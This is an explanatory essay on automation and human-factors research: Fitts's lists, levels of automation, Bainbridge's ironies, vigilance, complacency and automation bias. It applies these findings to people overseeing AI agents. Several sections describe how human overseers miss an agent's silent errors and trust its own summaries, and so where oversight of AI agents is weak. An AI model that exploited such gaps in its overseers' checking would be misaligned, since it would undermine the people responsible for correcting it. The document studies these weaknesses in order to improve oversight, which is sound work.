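# When humans should stay in the loop: what automation research says about overseeing AI agents

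## How automation changes the human's job

In human oversight of automation, a machine does a task while a person remains responsible for watching it and correcting it. Airline pilots work this way with autopilots, as do the operators of chemical plants, power stations and pipelines. More recently, people have begun to oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or command line to carry out tasks of many steps with little instruction along the way. Researchers in human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, noticed early on that automating part of a job also changes the part that remains, and that people are often bad at the new work. How far their findings apply to AI agents, and so when a human should stay in the loop, depends on why people are bad at it.

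Automation can leave people with the task of deciding what an unusual set of alarms means. When an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms reached its operators in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, almost immediately. The operators took them for signs of a "column separation", a gap in the liquid that can form where a pipe rises and falls with the terrain. The remedy for a column separation is more pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and drove more oil out through the break. They called in supervisors, who accepted the same diagnosis. More than 17 hours passed before someone at the site told them what had happened. The spill came to over 800,000 gallons, and the clean-up cost the company more than $1 billion. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to an older paper of the same name, recounts the case from the official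 investigation.

The Edmonton operators were overseers, the people responsible for watching an automated system and correcting it. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. An AI agent, for example, shows an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action, and waits. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. A *fully automated* system acts with no person approving or watching at the time. A car's airbag works this way because nobody could approve its firing in the milliseconds available. Many writers use "in the loop" loosely for anyone who stays involved, but approving every action and monitoring the system are quite different jobs.

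### Fitts's lists

The oldest method for deciding what to automate is a pair of lists. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air navigation and traffic control, which compared people with the machines of the day. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) summarises the comparison. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a rule), and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once. Taken literally,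 the lists imply that each function should go to whichever side does it better.

Fitts's group expected their 1951 list to become outdated, and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) surveyed 2,948 people in 103 countries. Respondents rated machines above people at detection, perception and long-term memory, the reverse of the 1951 list. The survey measured opinion rather than performance, but AI agents now also improvise, generalise from examples and choose between plans, so we can no longer safely assume that people are better at most of the abilities the list credited to them.

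A sharper dispute is over whether to compare people with machines at all. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two of the critics whom de Winter and Dodou answer, argued in 2002 that a machine that takes over a function does more than make up for a human weakness, because it also gives the people around it new strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, add that the comparison is always made on the engineer's terms, so a person can only look like a less reliable machine, and people's ability to adapt to gaps in a design is overlooked. De Winter and Dodou reply that engineers can use the lists to decide whether to automate a given function, but cannot use theories of human–machine partnership to do so. They have a point, although Fitts himself, in 1962, called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". But overseeing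 a machine is not one of the eleven functions on the lists. That job exists only once the machine has taken over the other functions, and a comparison made beforehand cannot show how well a person will do it.

Fitts's group urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one breaks down. They wrote that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand. They expected that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual flying, and they recommended giving people active tasks to keep them alert. These were predictions, and for some thirty years most readers of the report remembered only its lists.

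### Ten levels and four stages

The lists assign each function to either a human or a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes a finer scale, with ten levels of sharing work between a person and a computer. It was developed for the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. The table paraphrases the 2000 version by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which most later authors use. The right-hand column shows which arrangement each level corresponds to.

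| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Manual work |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The person acts, with advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person acts, with advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person acts, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human in the loop |
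| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Human on the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Human on the loop, if the person watches and can still stop it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Human on the loop only if the person keeps asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Close to fully automated |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Fully automated |

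Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of inattention. If the overseer does nothing, the machine waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

A single number also can't fully describe how automated a task is, because a machine may collect all the information for a decision and leave the decision itself to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does across all four stages. They meant the scheme to help people design systems as well as describe them.

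Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent to fix a fault in a company's billing software. The agent searches the code, reads the error logs, decides what the cause is and picks a fix on its own, so the first three stages are almost wholly automatic. The user's settings determine the level of the fourth stage. If the agent must ask for approval before every edit and command, that stage is at level 5, with the human in the loop. If the user lets it edit and run tests freely and checks on it occasionally, the stage is at about level 7, with the human on the loop. The same user may still insist on approving the finished change before its release to customers, which is level 5 again. So the agent has no single level, and the level one assigns depends on whether the "action" is each command or the whole repair.

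The phrase "human in the loop" obscures how late the human may get involved. A user who answers an approval prompt enters at the fourth stage, after the machine has finished the other three. The user can refuse, but has not read the logs or weighed the other possible fixes, and would need to do some of this to have good grounds for refusing.

The levels and stages are safer to use for describing automation than for predicting what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning caution that models of this kind, which rest on a theory of how people process information, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often disagree with real-life observations.

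### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how a high degree of automation affects the person who remains. She wrote mainly about process control, the running of industrial plants such as chemical works and power stations. By an irony she meant a set of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what people would expect.

Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient and would like to do without one. But designers make errors too, and she held that these can be a major source of trouble in operation. She gave no figures because, she wrote, people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. More important to her argument, a designer who tries to eliminate the operator automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest. The leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection,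 not chosen because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone is to do them.

The tasks left to the operator are to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge discusses taking over first.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Studies that Bainbridge cites compared experienced and inexperienced operators moving a process from one steady level to another. The experienced operators made as few actions as possible, and the output moved smoothly and quickly to its new level. With the inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when, so a former expert who has been watching an automated plant may have become a novice again. Such an operator can no longer control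 the process by feel and has to wait for the effect of each move. If the output then swings, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or the operator's own actions. Operators have to take over after something has already gone wrong, when they should be more skilled and less busy than average.

Strauch recognised the pattern in a cruise ship accident. A second mate who had just taken the watch found the ship turning more and more sharply under its automatic navigation system. He switched to manual steering and made the swings worse, until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. The swings closely resemble those of Bainbridge's oscillating plant, but it is less clear that rusty skill was to blame, because the mate did not know that two senior officers had entered unsuitable settings before leaving the bridge.

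A takeover also requires knowledge, and Bainbridge distinguishes two kinds. The first is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. People develop it by using it and seeing the results, and they can recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would have no such skills. The second kind is knowledge of the current state of the process. She calls this working storage, and later researchers usually discuss it as situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone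 who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and at first has to act on very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is harder than it seems. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, laboratory tests in which people look out for rare signals. From Norman Mackworth's 1950 work, she concluded that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source for no more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

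She thought a more serious difficulty was that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer decides faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge more generally whether its decisions seem acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why the operator's judgement should be trusted to check it.

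The job is also unpleasant. It is very boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little of the practice that operators in a plant with frequent alarms get through ordinary work.

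### Her remedies

Bainbridge did not want to go back to manual control. Her advice on human takeovers depends mostly on how fast a failure unfolds and how cheaply the process can be stopped. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Where failures develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, the response has to be automatic whatever the expense. If that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Where operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the process down by hand. For cases in between, practising emergency actions until they are second nature can give them more time. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because it cannot simply stop, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it.

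She recommends alarms to help people monitor automatic systems, and alarms on those alarms if necessary, but warns that a mass of flashing red lights will confuse people. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because one that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. She rejects making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting it.

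Operators could preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that isn't possible, they need practice on a simulator. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

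She also considers the reverse arrangement, in which the person stays in control and the computer helps, for instance by giving advice, catching errors or taking on some tasks when the person is overloaded. The experiments she cites had mixed results. In one pair of comparisons, people controlled a single process variable better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another study, computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

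### What she claimed and what she had shown

Much of Bainbridge's paper is reasoning from a small amount of evidence. She drew on the vigilance work, the comparisons of operators, the experiments on computer help, some research on training, and a preliminary study that correlated features of control systems with operators' stress and health. None of this research, as she describes it, followed people who oversaw a reliable system for a long time until it failed.

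Her argument includes claims that experiments could refute. She implies that people who oversee a reliable system will have a poor catch rate (the share of the system's errors they detect), and that long periods of good performance will make it worse. She also claims that someone who has to take over after only watching will respond more slowly or less well than someone who was in control all along, especially when time is short. Finally, she claims that skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, goes far enough to matter when the automation fails.

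Monitoring and taking over can be separate problems for someone overseeing an AI agent. A developer who reviews an agent's work the next morning has a monitoring problem but hardly any takeover problem. If the agent has been editing a separate copy of the files, stopping it does almost no harm, and Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Someone overseeing an agent that is deleting records from a live database is in a position much closer to a pilot's.

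The "impossible task" is more a logical argument than a prediction, and it relies on the often false assumption that checking a decision requires the ability to make it at least as well. A person who could never have solved an equation can put the solution back in and see that it works, and a developer can run tests on code that would have taken days to write. This objection is weaker when the tests are incomplete. If there is a silent error, a mistake that triggers no warning and passes the visible tests, the overseer must again judge whether the result looks acceptable.

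Later reviewers have mostly treated the paper as prophetic. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016, against 564 for Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's 1980 paper on flight-deck automation. He judged that its ironies were still unresolved, and he expects them to remain so for as long as people have to stand by for failures that designers did not foresee. His evidence is a series of accidents that fit her account. Accidents selected in this way can show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often overseers fail or how often they prevent an accident. He also reports that the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year around 1983, whereas when he wrote, its latest fatal accident to a commercial jet was in 2013. Strauch credits better equipment, procedures, supervision and training for the improvement. Automation spread through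 the cockpit over the same decades, so flying evidently became much safer despite the ironies.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) holds that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and adds five new ironies, including the difficulty of understanding AI systems and recognizing their limits. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, applies her points about vigilance, takeover and lost skill to generative AI, and acknowledges that it is extrapolating from cockpits and control rooms. The extrapolation is reasonable, but it overlooks a difference that bears on the impossible task. Bainbridge was thinking of decisions that a designer could specify in full, where a computer is the better judge of whether it has followed the rules. A user who gives an AI agent a two-line request has specified very little, so whether the agent did the right thing depends partly on what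 the user wanted, and the user is usually the better judge of that.

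## Why people stop checking reliable systems

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on watching from research that Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could watch effectively. Mackworth built a blank clock face with one pointer that moved one step every second but, at irregular intervals, jumped two steps. People watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

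Waiting can slow people's responses, apart from any effect of time on the job. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge each significant change it made. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People responded more slowly after longer gaps, even after accounting for how far into the session they were. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a minute or so with nothing to do is enough to slow someone down.

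### Rare targets

Rarity also changes what people report when they do look. Psychologists study this with search tasks, in which people look through a series of images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% just by making targets rarer. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes in the searcher when targets are rare.

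Their analysis separates two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. If H is the share of targets reported, F the share of target-free images wrongly reported, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

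criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A searcher who finds 90% of targets and wrongly reports one in 10% of clean images has a sensitivity of about 2.6 and a criterion of zero. If the criterion rises to 0.9 and sensitivity stays the same, the searcher finds only 65% of targets and wrongly reports one in about 1.5% of clean images. The pooled studies show this pattern. When targets were rare, the criterion rose sharply, by 1.8 on a standardised scale, and sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, so 1.8 is probably too high. But there is little doubt about the direction. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from non-targets, but they need more evidence before they report one.

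Other studies explain the same misses differently. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many were slips in responding by searchers who had got used to answering quickly and often knew that a target had been there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. These explanations call for different remedies. A chance to undo the last answer would help somebody who clicks through approval prompts too fast, but not somebody whose attention had drifted. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

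Feedback makes the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that searchers' criterion for reporting a target shifted more when they learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A developer whose AI agent passes its tests day after day gets similar feedback.

Searching and monitoring are different tasks, though. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals like those in Mackworth's clock test are gone in a moment, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Watching an agent work live resembles the clock test, but someone reviewing its finished changes can at least take as long as necessary, as with a scan.

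### The flight-task experiments

Unlike someone doing a search task, an overseer with other work has to decide whether to look at all. Checking a system that is nearly always right seldom turns up an error, so the overseer's limited attention shifts to tasks that need constant correction, where looking is usually useful. Human factors researchers call this shift *complacency* when the overseer checks the automated system less often than its real error rate warrants.

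The classic experiments are reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in detail what appears to be the main experiment, in which 24 people each completed four half-hour sessions.

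Each participant manually kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level, while the computer monitored four engine gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the gauge pointers shifted away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected this, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press the right key. The experimenters told participants to focus on the two manual tasks. They also said that the monitor was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

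For half the participants, the monitor's reliability stayed constant, with some getting a monitor that caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes and others one that caught 9. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the monitor's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. If people glanced at the gauges at regular intervals and had ten seconds to catch each failure, those results would correspond to looking about every 12 seconds and every 30 seconds, respectively.

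The gap was small in the first ten minutes and then grew. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the monitor off without warning, so participants had to handle every malfunction themselves. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved but never reached the level of the others.

In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability was constant. So competition from other work had hurt performance in the first experiment. The failures were easy enough to see, and half an hour was not too long to watch for them. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reached the same conclusion from a wider set of studies, and added that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not eliminate it. This is a problem for overseeing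 AI agents, because people mostly delegate work to an agent so they can do something else.

One result doesn't fit the attention account well. Among people whose automated monitor had constant reliability, it made no significant difference whether the monitor missed two malfunctions in ten minutes or seven. If people simply looked where it was most useful, those facing seven failures should have checked more. Following the psychologist Ellen Langer, the 1992 report suggests that people form a fixed view of a device early on and revise it only if the device's behaviour changes. A more recent paper, *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, raises the related possibility that busy operators stop tracking reliability for a while and rely on an earlier judgement because updating it takes effort.

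An AI agent's reliability varies from task to task, but that may not keep users alert if hard tasks are rare. The participants who stayed alert met low reliability in every other ten-minute period. A user whose agent has handled a month of routine jobs has had no recent reminder that it can fail when a hard one arrives. Telling people when to expect failures may substitute for experiencing them. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation missed one conflict between aircraft. People were more likely to notice the miss if it came when the instructions had led them to expect low reliability.

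### Failures that happen once

Even the better automated monitor in the flight experiments missed 12.5% of malfunctions, or one every five minutes. Few organisations would install a system that fails this often, so Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a session. About half the people who were also doing other tasks noticed the failure. Dick de Waard and colleagues got a similar result in 1999 with 20 participants in a driving simulator, where the car controlled its own speed and steering on an automated highway. Only half of the participants took back control when the system failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

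More recent work supports this. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation missed one target and wrongly reported another. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the wrong report. A wrong report puts something on the screen to examine, but an agent's silent errors are more like the miss, which left nothing to notice.

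Foroughi and colleagues also asked about trust, which fell among people who noticed the errors and rose among those who did not. An unnoticed error looks like a success, so missing errors makes the system seem more reliable than it is. If a monitor misses 12.5% of malfunctions and its overseer catches a third of those misses, the monitor appears to miss only about 4%. People who decide how much to check based on that experience will check too little and notice even fewer errors.

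A laboratory failure rate of 12% probably understates the problem for very reliable systems, because participants in the flight experiments knew that the monitor was imperfect, were reminded of this every few minutes, and worked only a few half-hour sessions. An overseer at work may go for months without seeing a failure. Detection can fall steeply when targets are very rare. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

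The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, about half of the participants caught the single failure, a higher rate than the 33% for frequent failures in the earlier experiment. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the tasks differed and an experiment with one failure per session gives each person only one chance to catch it. Nobody has tested the relationship by having people oversee the same system for months at several realistic failure rates, perhaps because that would be tedious and expensive.

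Reliability can also slip gradually, as it might when a provider updates the model behind an agent. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid, and pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse. People whose aid started out more reliable were slower to suspect a small decline, but also less likely to report one that hadn't happened. After 100 screens, an aid that started at 75% reliability had to drop by about 2.5 percentage points before a participant was as likely as not to report a decline, and one that started at 90% had to drop by about 4.6 points. When there had been no decline, a typical participant still had about a 31% chance of reporting one with the 75% aid, and about 9% with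 the 90% aid, according to the fitted model. After a drop of ten points, the chance of a report was over 90% for both.

### When an aid is worth having

Judging by the flight-task figures, a less reliable system is no safer overall, even though people check it more. A monitor that misses 2 of 16 malfunctions, with an overseer who catches a third of those misses, lets about 1.3 through. A monitor that misses 7, with an overseer who catches 82% of them, also lets about 1.3 through, and the overseer has far more to do. The overall result can be good even when the overseer's catch rate is poor, provided the few errors that get through are tolerable.

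People can do worse with an unreliable aid than with none. In 2007, Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled about 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and plotted how much each aid helped or hurt performance against its reliability. The fitted line crossed zero at about 70% reliability, below which the aids hurt performance on average. Wickens and Dixon also found that people relied more on imperfect aids when their workload was high, which is when they had the least attention to spare for checking them.

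The 70% figure that designers often quote as a rule is a point on a line through scattered results from different tasks, and there is no good reason for the break-even point to be the same everywhere. Someone who always follows an aid will be as accurate as the aid, so one that is right 60% of the time helps a person who would otherwise be guessing between two options, and harms one who would have been right 90% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 study of shape classification, found that an aid's benefit depended on the difficulty of the task as well as on reliability. In one of its two experiments, valid cues improved efficiency more when the task was hard, but this was less apparent when participants were given a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or no aid in random order.

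The effort it takes to tell good output from bad matters at least as much as how often the agent is right. A coding agent that repairs half the faults it attempts is well worth using if tests reliably catch the failed repairs. An agent that sends payments correctly 95% of the time may not be, if each error costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to discover.

### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers think that complacency explains nothing. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a "folk model", a familiar word that stands in for an explanation. For example, an investigator might say that a crew missed warning signs because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the signs, so the label just renames the outcome. No observation could refute this kind of explanation, and it shifts attention from the design of the equipment to the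 character of the people using it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly to defend three related concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure these separately from performance and use them to make falsifiable predictions. The same defence works for complacency only if researchers measure checking directly. Foroughi and colleagues tracked eye movements to do this, and found that people who detected the failures looked longer at the central sensor feed and returned to it more often. Tracking eye movements is better than inferring inattention from a missed error, although some of the extra looking may have come after people noticed that something was wrong.

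Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. To call someone complacent, we need to know how often they should have checked as well as how often they did, and a reliable system may hardly ever need checking. A person with several things to watch will miss some failures even if they divide their attention in the best possible way.

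A simple model makes the point concrete. Suppose faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and each does harm h per hour until a check finds it. Each check costs k. Someone who checks every T hours pays k/T per hour for checking and, since a fault runs for T/2 hours on average before discovery, λhT/2 for harm. The total is lowest when

T = √(2k / λh)

It is right to check a more reliable system less often, but the best interval between checks grows only with the square root of reliability. If the system becomes a hundred times more reliable, the interval becomes ten times longer. The interval also shrinks as the potential harm grows, so an agent with access to a live database needs more frequent checks than an equally reliable one that drafts emails. This calculation assumes that a check always finds the fault, but most human reviewers miss some faults.

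The flight experiments offer some evidence of complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard. Participants with constant and with varying reliability had the same instructions and, averaged over each group, faced the same number of failures. If catching 33% of failures reflected the best use of attention, the participants who caught 82% should have done worse on their other tasks. But Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the tracking and fuel tasks. Similarly, Bowden and colleagues found that automation in air traffic control reduced people's workload but did not improve their performance on the tasks they still did by hand. Both results suggest that people partly waste the attention they withdraw from the automation. The participants in the flight experiments can still be defended on the grounds that they had been told to concentrate on the manual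 tasks and lost nothing by missing a failure. On balance, the effect is real, and "complacency" is a fair name for it when someone has compared the checking with what the situation required, which accident reports rarely do.

### The Royal Majesty

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, 17 miles off course. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the cable to the ship's satellite-navigation antenna had separated within about an hour of departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It indicated the change with a brief sound and small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours. Nobody was hurt, but the accident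 cost the company about $7 million.

The Board named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, poor training and faults in the system's design as causes. The officers had not stopped checking, although the case looks like complacency about equipment that had worked well for years. They plotted the ship's position every hour, as the rules required, but they took the position from the same receiver that the autopilot was using, so the chart always showed the ship on course. A separate radio-navigation receiver on the bridge would have given the true position, but nobody compared the two. Later, an officer saw an object on the radar about where he expected a buoy and assumed it was that buoy.

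Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is partly persuasive here, because "complacency" suggests that the officers should have checked more often, and plotting the same false position every ten minutes would not have saved the ship. They needed an independent check, such as looking at the other receiver. Users of AI agents can easily make the same mistake by relying on the agent's own summary of its work. If the agent has wrongly recorded a fault as fixed, the summary will list it as fixed, however carefully the user reads it. Running the billing software on a few real invoices would provide an independent check.

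## Why people accept wrong advice from machines

Nobody on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty* looked at the second receiver, which had the ship's correct position, but people can also act on a machine's wrong information when the correct information is in front of them. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported a simulator experiment with 25 airline pilots. During one flight, a message on the warning display indicated an engine fire, but the engine's instruments read normally and there was no other sign of fire. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down. Yet the same pilots said on a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough to establish a fire, and that without other evidence it would be safer to leave the engine idling. About two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

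*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, despite available evidence to the contrary. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines two kinds of mistake that result. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, and a *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the machine. Shutting down a healthy engine was a commission error. The pilots also made omission errors, overlooking roughly half of the faults that the automation did not flag.

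Complacency alone can cause an omission error, but a commission error usually starts with the person paying attention to the advice. An overseer who never opens an agent's report is complacent. Automation bias occurs when an overseer reads in the report that a customer was billed twice and issues the refund, despite having a bank record open that shows a single payment.

### With and without an aid

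Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in 1999 with 80 students and a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges, and half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was highly reliable, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The gauges were always right, and the experimenters had told the students so.

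The aid failed to announce six events. Students working without the aid caught 97% of them, compared with 59% for students who had it. The events were therefore easy to see, and having the aid made people miss them. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though a correct gauge contradicted it.

Siding with a machine against other evidence is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a gauge 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them must be right, the aid is right about 83% of the time. This reasoning doesn't excuse the students, whose gauges were never wrong. The pilots had a partial excuse because ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing one engine's thrust, but they said idling the engine would have been the better precaution.

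### How the mistake happens

Somebody who follows bad advice may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have looked and discounted it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two experiments designed to distinguish these possibilities. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the cause and suggested a repair. Participants could verify the diagnosis against the relevant readings, which stayed hidden until clicked, so the experimenters knew which readings each participant had checked.

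When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Among participants who had checked everything, only a minority made the error. Commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, are therefore often a result of complacency when making the decision, as the person reads the advice but doesn't verify it.

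Manzey and colleagues found that some participants in their experiments opened the right readings and still accepted wrong advice. Some discounted what they saw, and others seem to have looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Requiring reviewers to open the log before approving an agent's action would help with skipped checks, but not with these failures.

Studies disagree about whether a wrong aid does more harm when it recommends an action as well as a diagnosis. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested pilots with two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the advice was right. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The aid that recommended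 an action did more damage. But Manzey and colleagues, testing 56 engineering students on the life-support task, found about as much automation bias with an aid that only diagnosed the fault as with one that would also carry out the repair. They also describe an earlier study in which people checked more carefully when the aid would act unless they vetoed it, although differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret. When an AI agent asks for approval, it is recommending an action, as the second icing aid did.

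### Accountability, training and a second person

Mosier and Skitka's group tried several remedies, including making people accountable. In the 1998 experiment, they told some pilots that they would have to justify their performance in an interview. This made no difference, although pilots who *felt* more accountable for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. In a study published in 2000, holding students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did work. Perhaps professional pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. The kind of accountability also matters, because having to answer for speed gives people no added reason to check.

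Teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. When the researchers repeated this with professional aircrews in 2001, neither the training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any effect. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is slightly too strong, since training did reduce one type of error among students, but warnings are not a reliable fix.

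A second crew member did not help either. Pairs, of students and then of pilots, were as likely as individuals to miss what the automation missed and to follow it when it was wrong. This is worse than it may sound. If two people each catch 59% of errors and their misses are independent, at least one of them will catch

1 − (0.41 × 0.41) = 83%.

When two people catch no more errors than one person would alone, they must be missing mostly the same ones, presumably because they are looking at the same display and each expects the other to speak up.

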